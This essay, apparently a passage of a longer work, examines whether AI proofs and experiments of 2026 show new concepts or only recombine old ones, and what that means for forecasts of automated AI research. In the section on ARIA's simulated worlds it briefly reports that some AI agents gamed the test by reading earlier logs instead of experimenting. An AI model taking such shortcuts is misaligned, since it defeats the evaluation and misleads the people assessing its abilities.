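The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. Its important zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they all lie on the line down the middle, where the real part is ½. The further the zeros can be from this line, the less evenly the primes may be spread.

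In October 2026, a general OpenAI model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof used hidden connections between old concepts and introduced no new ones, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would have to. Alexander Dunn, whose work with Maksym Radziwiłł supplied some of its techniques, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł called the implications "staggering".

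According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), AI had already shown that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function is more than 3/8 from the critical line. The real part of each zero is then at most 7/8, so the error in a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is at most about x^(7/8), apart from slowly growing factors. The full hypothesis lowers this limit to about x^(1/2). If x is 10¹⁶, the two limits are roughly 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

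On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had obtained a proof of the full hypothesis with Anthropic's models. The proof, which is 17.4 million lines of Lean, also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Alpöge tried to produce a human-readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

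Tao's very early impression was that the proof uses the full power of recent work in two large fields: the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry, and arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study equations in whole numbers. His impression suggests that many of the ideas in the proof were old, but a proof can rely heavily on existing theory and still add a decisive new concept. The Lean file defines every object it uses, so it must contain any new concept. Counting definitions won't identify that concept, because most definitions in a formal proof are only convenient abbreviations. For now, the most celebrated of these proofs provides almost no evidence about which kind of creativity produced it.

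### A code that specialists did not recognise

The clearest report of a new concept concerns the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October release. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, wrote in her first reactions that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a way of writing out a choice with so much repetition that a test can detect errors by looking at only a few positions. Specialists knew the "long code" and the "short code", but Moshkovitz recognised neither in the recursive construction that OpenAI's model used.

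If Moshkovitz's reading is right, the model supplied an object that specialists did not have, and the proof depends on it. But she wrote this on the evening of the release, about a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help. She also thought that another proof might exist using the half-space code, which she considers more natural. If so, the old concepts would have been enough, and the answer to the fourth question, whether the change made possible something that was impossible before, would be no. The new code, though unfamiliar, also belongs to a family of codes with noise tests that specialists had studied for decades. It is a better candidate for transformation than anything in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but a shallower change than a theory that did without codes.

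### Hard problems do not always need new concepts

A problem is difficult if able people have tried for a long time to solve it and failed, and a concept is novel if it differs enough from the ones they already had. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no novel concept, which shows that a problem can be difficult without requiring one.

Matrix multiplication is another example. The number of operations in the best theoretical methods grew as about n^2.37, more slowly than in AlphaEvolve's. OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, using what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. In November the company proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier than P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in computer science. His astonishment is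 good evidence that the result was difficult to prove, but it does not show whether the proof needed new concepts.

Surprise can also come from a mistaken guess. Most specialists believed that the time needed to multiply two n-digit numbers could not grow more slowly than n log n, until OpenAI's model found a method that does slightly better. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the bound "utterly ridiculous" and credits the model with "brilliant ideas". No rule of the field had excluded a faster method, so a search within the old rules could have proved the specialists wrong, even though the reaction resembles the astonishment that Boden associates with transformation.

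Mathematicians' own comparisons also suggest exploration in Boden's sense. Buckmaster called September's events a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the Riemann proof to Move 37, which astonished Go experts when AlphaGo played it in 2016. The comparisons are apt for strength, but both programs won without changing the rules of their games.

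The difference matters if, as Tao believes, solving a famous problem is a stand-in for the real goal, which is insight. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

The insight may still come later, from readers. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that the first versions of major human proofs were often messy too. He understood one of them, Johan Håstad's proof of the switching lemma, only years later, after he and Sophie Laplante had written a new proof in different terms. If someone eventually explains the Riemann proof through a new concept, it may be hard to tell whether the concept was in the 17.4 million lines or came from the reader.

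### Collins: new language needs a community

A few days after OpenAI's September announcement, Collins argued that language models cannot do frontier science. He locates human intelligence in groups rather than individual brains. English, for example, did not exist before there was a group of English speakers, and no single speaker controls how it develops. Scientists likewise learn the language of their specialism by immersion among the people who use it. Language models imitate those people so well that they seem to belong to the group, except on very close inspection. At the frontier, however, scientists have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, inventing new language as they do. A model that only imitates existing language takes no part in that agreement.

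The 2026 proofs do not refute this, because Collins counts mathematical problems among the closed spaces in which computers can make discoveries. He also describes a "hypernormal" science, such as molecular biology, in which researchers explore a domain whose entities and relationships they no longer dispute. People chose the theorems above for the models to prove, and mathematicians had already stated each one precisely and agreed that it was worth proving. The proofs do show that a closed space can include problems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

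A better reply is that proposing a concept and adopting it are separate steps. Kekulé proposed the benzene ring on his own, and other chemists argued about it for years before adopting it. Collins gives good reasons to think that adoption needs a community, but they do not show that the proposal must come from a member. Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof is a possible counterexample, because she describes a concept that came from outside the community and that specialists had no name for. Those specialists will now decide whether "some alien craziness", as she called it, becomes part of their ordinary vocabulary.

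De Toffoli and Duede make a related argument that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Alpöge's Lean file doesn't meet that standard, though it still establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The objection is much weaker against the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Blanc and colleagues dated their exposition 7 November, one day after PSI's announcement, although PSI had shown them the proof earlier. They used Anthropic's public models to prepare the exposition, so AI also helped with the understanding that De Toffoli and Duede ask for.

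### Sutton: discovery needs experience

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has a different reason for doubt. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and learns to earn more of them. A supervised generative model instead learns to reproduce examples, such as sentences that people wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that human data cannot contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people understand.

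They support this with a thought experiment. A model that learned to reason from the experts of 300 years ago would have explained the physical world in Newton's terms, and one that learned from much older experts would have explained it by spirits. People moved past each of these views by testing ideas against the world and revising them. A model that only imitates people does not test its ideas this way, so it will repeat the errors of its time along with the knowledge.

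New ideas can be combinations of old ones, so Silver and Sutton's premise that human data lack the new theorem does not by itself show that an imitator cannot reach it. Human data did not contain the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but by Dunn's account they did contain the ideas, and a model that has learned those ideas may combine them in a way nobody has written down. Silver and Sutton's argument is much stronger for transformation, because imitation gives a model no reason to break a rule that every example follows.

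A defender of Sutton can answer that discovery takes more than producing a combination, because the system also has to find out that this combination works and the others do not. The proofs support this answer. PSI's system checked its work with Lean, and a proof checker counts as a source of experience because it rejects errors whether or not people share them. Silver and Sutton themselves praise AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

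The 2026 models were not trained purely by imitation either. Companies now routinely add reinforcement learning to the training of their general models, often on mathematical problems with checkable answers. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models cannot make discoveries, but they are little evidence of what imitation alone can achieve. To test imitation alone, someone would have to take a model trained only on human text, withhold the proof checker and see whether the model could still tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

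## Experiments that measure the three kinds in language models

Specialists had to read the 2026 proofs before anyone could judge them, but in an experiment researchers can set the rules in advance, so that anyone can check whether a model's output follows them. This works well for combination and exploration but is much harder for transformation, because the best output would be one that the old rules exclude.

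### Small tasks for combination and exploration

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents four tasks that a computer can mark. Two represent combinational creativity. In the simpler one, each "parent" symbol has a set of "children". The model learns from examples that list two children and then their shared parent, and must then produce new triplets of the same kind. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", whose answer connects two otherwise unrelated words. The harder task is to find three symbols that are all linked to one another.

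The two tasks for exploratory creativity don't require the model to remember links. In one, the model writes a jumbled list of pairs that must form a closed circle, and in the other, the pairs must form a line. For example, the pairs (3,1), (4,2), (1,4) and (2,3) form the circle 3→1→4→2→3. An answer doesn't count as new if it only changes the numbers and keeps the same jumbled order.

The score is the same for all four tasks:

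score = (number of different outputs that are correct and not in the training data) / (number of outputs)

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs. If 50 copy training examples, 10 break the rule, and the other 40 include 25 different answers, the score is 0.25.

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this keeps a model from learning the easy way to produce a triplet of two children and their parent, which is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. The parent comes last in the training examples, so the model can predict it by looking up what the two children have in common, and it never learns to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn which children go together, pair by pair. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, compared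 with 1,000 links between parents and children.

The results fit this explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, and its score on the combination tasks rose almost fivefold. The models trained to predict one token at a time failed mainly by repeating their training data. However, these were small models that learned only from examples, so the experiment is better evidence about a training method than about the general models of 2026.

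A program decides whether an answer is correct, so there are no raters to disagree. But the program also keeps the conceptual space fixed. Even in the combination tasks, the graph of parents and children determines every acceptable triplet before the model writes anything. If a model invented a worthwhile new kind of triplet, the program would mark it as an error. Nagarajan and colleagues say that they do not study transformation.

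### Prompts that order a change of rule

*Universe of Thoughts*, by Yuto Suzuki and Farnoush Banaei-Kashani, does attempt transformation. It gives a language model a separate procedure for each of Boden's kinds:

- For combination, the model finds a problem in a distant field, solves it, extracts the mechanism and applies it to the original problem.
- For exploration, it starts from an existing solution and looks for similar ones under the same rules.
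- For transformation, it changes an assumption that the task does not require, then solves the problem under the new rules.

The transformational procedure keeps a new rule only if the problem stays the same and still has its main difficulty. This stops the model from assuming the difficulty away.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tried the procedures on three design problems: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, pricing electricity to reduce peak demand, and increasing contact between social groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced ten answers for each method on each problem. Ten PhD students rated answers for novelty and usefulness, and the creativity score is the mean of the two ratings.

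| Method | Bridge | Electricity | Social contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Exploratory | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Transformational | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Best of four ordinary prompting methods | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, for reference | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The transformational procedure did best on the bridge and electricity problems. But on 100 scientific problems from the HypoArena benchmark, where Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani used a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, it came sixth of seven methods, winning 17.3 per cent of its pairwise comparisons. The exploratory procedure came first with 32.7 per cent. With another small model, a plain request for a hypothesis beat all three procedures.

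These scores measure whether an answer is new and useful, not whether the old rules excluded it. A more relevant experiment compared the full transformational procedure with a version that left out only the change of rule. A language model acting as judge preferred the full version in 54.2 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent by chance. With only 100 problems, a difference this small could easily be luck. A larger difference would show that the answers were better, but showing transformation would also require checking that each answer violated the assumption the model had dropped.

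Such a check would matter because the model sometimes changed a rule and then wrote a final hypothesis that didn't use the change. When Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani made the model work out the consequences of the new rule in some of these failures, its average rank improved from seventh to between second and third. The prompt told the model to change a rule and let it choose which one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would recognise by itself that its rules were the obstacle.

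The students' scores had a correlation of 0.708 with those of an automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This figure compares averages for whole methods, so it doesn't show disagreement about particular answers. Some of the averages also differ sharply. On the electricity problem, the combinational procedure ranked second of seven by the automated scores but sixth by the students'.

### What scientists made of the ideas

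Ten students are a small panel, and they were not specialists in electricity pricing. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead asked scientists about their own research. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract the puzzle each paper addressed. They removed material that revealed the authors' own hypotheses, then had 26 language models propose answers. Each participating author rated five answers for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

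The models seldom proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model proposed one far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper or access to the web did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists publish few null results, so models rarely encounter them in training.

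Boden listed considering the negative among the heuristics that could have led Kekulé to the benzene ring, so a reluctance to propose negatives might make transformation less likely. But a null hypothesis usually leaves the conceptual space unchanged. "This drug has no effect on that disease" uses the same concepts as the claim it denies. A null can lead to a transformation if it undermines a concept, as when physicists gave up the ether, the supposed medium of light, some years after Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it.

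The survey does not sort ideas by Boden's kinds, and scientists would probably give a transformational idea low ratings. In the statistical model of what they were willing to pursue, probability had a weight of 0.31 and novelty only 0.12. An idea that breaks a rule of the field will look improbable to people who accept the rule. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. Low ratings could therefore mean either that an idea is bad or that it is the kind Boden expected to perplex people at first. The scientists also knew that the ideas came from AI, which may have affected their ratings.

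Because each scientist rated ideas from their own paper, the survey could not measure whether experts agree about the same idea. Bao and colleagues estimated such agreement from 26,731 conference submissions. When independent reviewers compared two submissions to the same conference, they agreed on the better one 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Any test that relies on one expert's opinion of an idea is therefore very noisy.

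Automated judges did worse, and no general language model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. The judges gave nearly everything a fairly good score, and they rated the models' ideas as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' ideas an average novelty score of 7.30 on a nine-point scale and the authors' ideas 6.20. This weakens the HypoArena rankings, which also came from a language model. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences did better. Given two biology ideas, it correctly predicted which one a scientist would find more novel 69 per cent of the time. But it learned what scientists value now, and a transformation may change that.

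*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a method that looks for research directions that make sense but that people are unlikely to think of. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each reviewed four ideas, one from each method compared. The 40 reviews covered 40 ideas, an average of only one review per idea. The raters judged how obvious and how novel each idea was, which measures its distance from familiar thinking. In Boden's terms, the ideas this method looks for are improbable, but the test does not show that they were impossible under existing rules.

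### Training a model on the past

Historical discoveries are a better test for a changed rule, because people already know the old rule and its replacement. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is the best-known proponent of such a test. In February 2026, Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported his proposal to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said, meaning artificial general intelligence.

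In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that acts across a space with fixed geometry. In general relativity, matter and energy curve space and time. Moving from the first theory to the second would be an R-transformation by almost any description. One objection to measuring transformation in advance is that the test's designer must first imagine the new space. This test avoids that objection because Einstein has already supplied the space. Physicists can also compare a system's equations with his, so judging a complete success would need little subjective rating.

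The 1911 cutoff makes the task easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. A model trained on this work would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry and find the equations, but it would not have to start from Newtonian physics. A 1904 cutoff would require a larger transformation.

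Several groups have built models with historical cutoffs, though mostly for other purposes. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one called TypewriterLM and compared it with four others. They asked each model about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave accurate information that was not in the question, even without the right year.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
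|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Economic historians have also built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840.

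The most direct attempt to reproduce a historical discovery is Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text written before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Nature* feature, describes how Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. One output described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, producing plausible language about physics without working out how the observations were related.

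The remark about pulses is weak evidence even of a partial success. Newton had already described light as a stream of particles, so a model trained on old books could have picked up something similar from them. Einstein's new rule was that light carries energy in portions proportional to its frequency. A model that stated this relation and used it to explain the photoelectric effect would be much better evidence. Without such a standard, a generous reader can read a discovery into a vague sentence, much as Lenat's labels made AM's concepts look more impressive.

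Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who cannot tell gravity from acceleration. This was one of the main steps towards general relativity, so if the model had found the theory, its success would have been partly due to Hla's prompt.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested their 1930 model on Python, a programming language no one in 1930 could have known. After seeing a few example programs, it solved some very simple problems. Given a function that shifts each letter of a message forward five places, it wrote one that shifts them back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. This is an impressive generalisation for a model that had never seen a computer program before these examples, but the model only followed the rules of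 the language that the examples supplied.

### What a failure would mean

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) expects language models to fail Hassabis's test because they have no mechanism for abduction, the kind of inference that proposes a new explanation. The other two kinds are deduction, which applies a rule to a case, and induction, which derives a rule from many cases. Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed an abductive "jump". The paper proposes giving AI systems models of the physical world in which they could simulate experiences like the one in Einstein's lift.

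The historical part of Zahavy's argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a language model can't propose explanations. Google's AI co-scientist proposed one that matched unpublished experiments. It built that explanation from familiar parts, however, so Zahavy may still be right that language models can't propose explanations that need new axioms.

Hla's failure does not settle the question either, because today's historical models are too weak. Even talkie, the largest in the table, recalled only about half the earlier events it was asked about. The supply of old text limits how far these models can improve. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If a model at that level failed to find general relativity, it might be because the model was weak in general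 rather than unable to change rules.

Language is another limitation. TypewriterLM and talkie learned mainly from English, but Einstein published his early papers on relativity in German, and much of the mathematics of curved spaces he needed was in German, French or Italian. A fair test would have to include these works in the training data, or a model might fail for lack of material that Einstein had.

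### How later knowledge gets in

A success would be just as hard to interpret if the training text contained anything from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but talkie still knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later knowledge can enter in several ways:

- A library may record a journal under the year it began. Luo and colleagues traced their model's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to long-running series that had started before 1913.
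- A modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old book.
- Software that reads scanned pages may insert modern facts. Older software makes so many errors that, for the same computing power, a model learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as from human transcriptions.
- A modern model may help with the later training. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to converse with it, and an earlier version came out of this training writing in the style of internet lists.

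Luo and colleagues tried to prevent the last of these by restricting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words, but a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

The leakage rates in the table may be too low, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of what leaked into it. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events before its cutoff, so the 0.6 per cent of later events it recalled probably understates how much leaked. Even a low average rate would not be enough for Hassabis's test, since one popular article about curved spacetime could spoil it. The testers would have to search the training text for that concept.

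### Tests without old text

Other researchers use existing models instead of training new ones. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tests prompts that tell a modern model to answer as if its knowledge ended in a given year. Such a prompt may change what the model writes, but it doesn't remove what it learned, so it cannot show that a discovery was independent. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. This makes it harder for a model to recite an answer, though it may still recognise a famous idea described in plain words.

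A simulated world can have rules that no book contains. ARIA (2026), the British government's research and invention agency, lets AI agents experiment in such worlds and scores how well they work out the hidden rules. Leaks were still a problem, because some agents tried to read earlier logs, when these were visible, instead of doing new experiments. If testers prevent such leaks, they can compare an agent's answer with the true rules without a panel of raters. But finding a hidden rule counts as transformational creativity only if the agent's initial concepts could not express it. Otherwise the agent is doing what BACON did, with more freedom to choose its data.

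According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at MIT gave an orbital-mechanics model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions. They found a different, incorrect law for each system. Unlike ratings of novelty, such a test can distinguish a model that has learned a new general rule from one that only predicts well.

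## Whether the distinction can guide forecasts about automated AI research

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. Boden's division suggests an argument that such research will eventually stall:

1. AI systems explore conceptual spaces but do not transform them.
2. A new paradigm in AI, meaning a new set of basic methods that most researchers share, requires a transformation.
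3. Automated AI research will therefore refine present methods and then slow down.

Zahavy and Collins each defend something close to the first claim, since they doubt that language models can supply new axioms or new scientific language. Their arguments concern science in general, not the pace of AI research. Newman, Khan and colleagues describe divided opinion on that pace in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI's role in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

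In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo finds it plausible that present AI systems learn little once in use and need far more data than people do. But he doubts that AI must overcome these limits before it can dramatically speed up AI research. He expects the speed-up to come first and automated research to produce the new paradigms soon afterwards.

### Research taste in forecasting models

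The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, models two skills that AI research needs. Coding skill lets a company run its experiments sooner. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model estimates when AI could do all of a company's coding, then when AI's taste will match that of the best human researcher, and finally how fast such an AI could improve itself.

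The last estimate depends heavily on a ratio, b. Suppose better taste alone makes AI research twice as fast, then four times, then eight times, while computing power and coding ability stay fixed. Each doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take about 3.2 years when b is 0.7 and about 26 years when b is 1.2. In the December 2025 version of the model, the median b was 1.2, but b was below 1 in 38 per cent of the simulations. The value of b depends on how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than average ones, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

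This calculation does not use Boden's distinction. A well-chosen experiment counts the same whether it tunes an existing method or starts a new one. If changing the rules were a separate skill that lagged behind the rest, the model's forecasts would be too optimistic. The project estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures, so the estimate would not reflect such a lag unless some of those measures tested that skill. But the exhaustion of a paradigm would appear in the model as ideas becoming harder to find.

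In November 2026 the project sharply shortened its forecasts. The non-profit evaluator METR had studied Anthropic's research from the inside and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

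Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 per cent. They now expect AI to make all human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste as a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.

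The model behind these forecasts infers AI's "taste" from the pace of progress. In the median simulation that fits the 1.7 figure, AI's taste already equalled an average human researcher's in September 2026. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested taste directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers had preferred, over 92 pairs. It put human experts' accuracy at 77 per cent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the others did no better than chance. The test covers only safety research, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result does not refute the forecast, but it makes it more likely that some of the speed-up came from skills other than taste, such as coding.

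Forecasts also depend on the economist's question of what limits growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. He finds strong evidence for early automation and moderate evidence for continuing acceleration. A doubling of pace without a matching jump in computing power rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops extra labour from speeding up progress at all. But such a shortage could still become a limit later, and some algorithms may emerge only when companies train at larger scales. Either limit would slow progress however creative the researchers were. Outsiders can't easily check METR's view that no bottleneck is in sight, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

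### Three advances under two descriptions

The claim that new paradigms require transformation is easiest to test on past advances in AI research. Three of the most important are backpropagation, the transformer and training on checkable rewards.

Backpropagation works out how much each adjustable number, or weight, in a neural network contributed to an error. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers:

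y = w₂ · f(w₁x)

Here x is the input, y the output, and f the function that decides how strongly the middle unit responds. If the correct answer is t and the error is ½(y − t)², the slope of the error with respect to the first weight is

(y − t) · w₂ · f′(w₁x) · x

where f′ is the slope of f. In the perceptrons of the 1950s and 1960s, f was a step: a unit was either on or off. A step is flat everywhere except at the jump, so f′ is zero, the whole product is zero, and the error gives no hint about how to change w₁. With a smooth curve in place of the step, the formula tells the network which way to move. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986.

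Backpropagation needed an R-transformation if the space is networks of on-off units, because the rules of that space exclude smooth units. But the method was already in the space if we define it as all formulas with adjustable numbers that a program improves by following the slope of an error. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described following a slope downhill in 1847, and the rule for multiplying slopes through a chain of functions is even older.

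Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Most earlier translation systems were recurrent, which means they read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. Some also used attention, which lets a system look back at the most relevant words. The transformer dropped recurrence and relied on attention to connect the words. This looks like Kekulé's heuristic of dropping a constraint. It was a transformation within the space of recurrent networks, but one more design within the larger space of layered networks trained by backpropagation. Recurrence was not universal even among earlier translation systems, because other researchers had already built some that used convolutions instead, which process neighbouring words together.

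Training on checkable rewards became prominent with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The language model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Earlier language models learned mainly by imitating human text and then from people's ratings. The new method changed a rule if the space includes only those two sources of instruction, but not if it includes any program that adjusts itself to earn more reward, because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had already learned Go from wins and losses in 2017.

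| Advance | Narrow space, in which it was a transformation | Wide space, in which it was exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Networks of on-off units | Adjustable formulas improved by following the slope of an error |
| Transformer | Recurrent networks for language | Layered networks trained by backpropagation |
| Checkable rewards | Language models that learn from human text and ratings | Programs that adjust themselves to earn reward |

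In each case, the classification depends on a single rule: the step, the recurrence, or the human source of instruction. If Thagard is right that every discovery is a combination, all three advances are also combinations.

This is a problem for the argument that AI research will stall, because both of the argument's claims must be true under the same description. Under descriptions as wide as those in the last column, AI systems have only explored, but so did the people who made these advances, and their exploration was enough to create new paradigms. Under sufficiently narrow descriptions, the advances were transformations, but AI systems have made transformations too, such as Claude's removal of the commuting projections in its work on invariant subspaces.

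A defender of the distinction can choose an intermediate description and count only changes to rules that most specialists had followed for years. By that standard, the change from on-off to smooth units was a transformation, and the transformer architecture was a borderline case. Claude's change was not a transformation, because the construction was only about a month old. AI systems have no clear success of this kind, unless the unfamiliar code in the Unique Games proof turns out to be one. In AI research itself, the AI Scientist's accepted paper tested an idea within an established field.

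The argument has a defensible version, but it rests on a short record. General models began settling long-open mathematical problems only in 2026, and people chose the problems. A system asked to prove a given theorem has little opportunity to change what its field studies. The record is therefore equally consistent with an inability to transform a field and a lack of opportunity to do so.

A slowdown would not follow at once either, because people could keep supplying new paradigms while AI explored each one faster than before. Kokotajlo also thinks it is plausible that much larger versions of present systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, could automate nearly all AI research. Whether progress slows depends on how much useful work remains within present methods, and classifying that work as "exploration" does not measure how much there is.

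### What a useful predictor needs

A label such as "transformational" can help a forecaster only if judges working separately agree on when it applies, they can apply it before the outcome is known, and it predicts later progress better than chance.

Researchers would probably disagree about whether a given piece of machine-learning work explores a space of ideas or transforms it. Boden herself says the line between the two is clearest in well-defined spaces, such as a shape grammar for Prairie houses. Machine-learning research has no such grammar, only habits, budgets and unwritten expectations about what will work, and these vary between laboratories. Specialists disagree even on easier judgements, as conference reviewers do when choosing between two submissions. When Baig and colleagues asked researchers to score proposals, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers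 only 53 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. The figure rose to 68 per cent after the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements made with strong confidence.

Discussion might also help judges agree on whether a discovery is transformational, particularly if someone wrote down the conceptual space first. Two judges who both start from "recurrent networks for language" would probably give the transformer the same label. But they would agree because someone had chosen that description for them, and another description would have led them to agree just as much on the opposite label.

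People can sometimes classify a finished idea early, as in 2017, when a reader could see on the day of publication that the transformer had no recurrence. Predicting a stall is harder, because the forecaster has to say, before anyone knows what the next large advance is, that it will break a rule. An idea's success also affects how people classify it later, and they call the transformer a new paradigm partly because the whole field adopted it.

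Forecasts can't assume that a design that breaks a more basic rule will have more influence. Also in 2017, Hinton and two colleagues presented capsule networks, in which small groups of units pass on a list of numbers describing an object's position and other properties, rather than one number per unit. This changed a more basic assumption than recurrence, but capsule networks have had little influence on the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 used largely the same design as GPT-2, with over a hundred times as many weights, and it could do many tasks from a few examples that GPT-2 could not.

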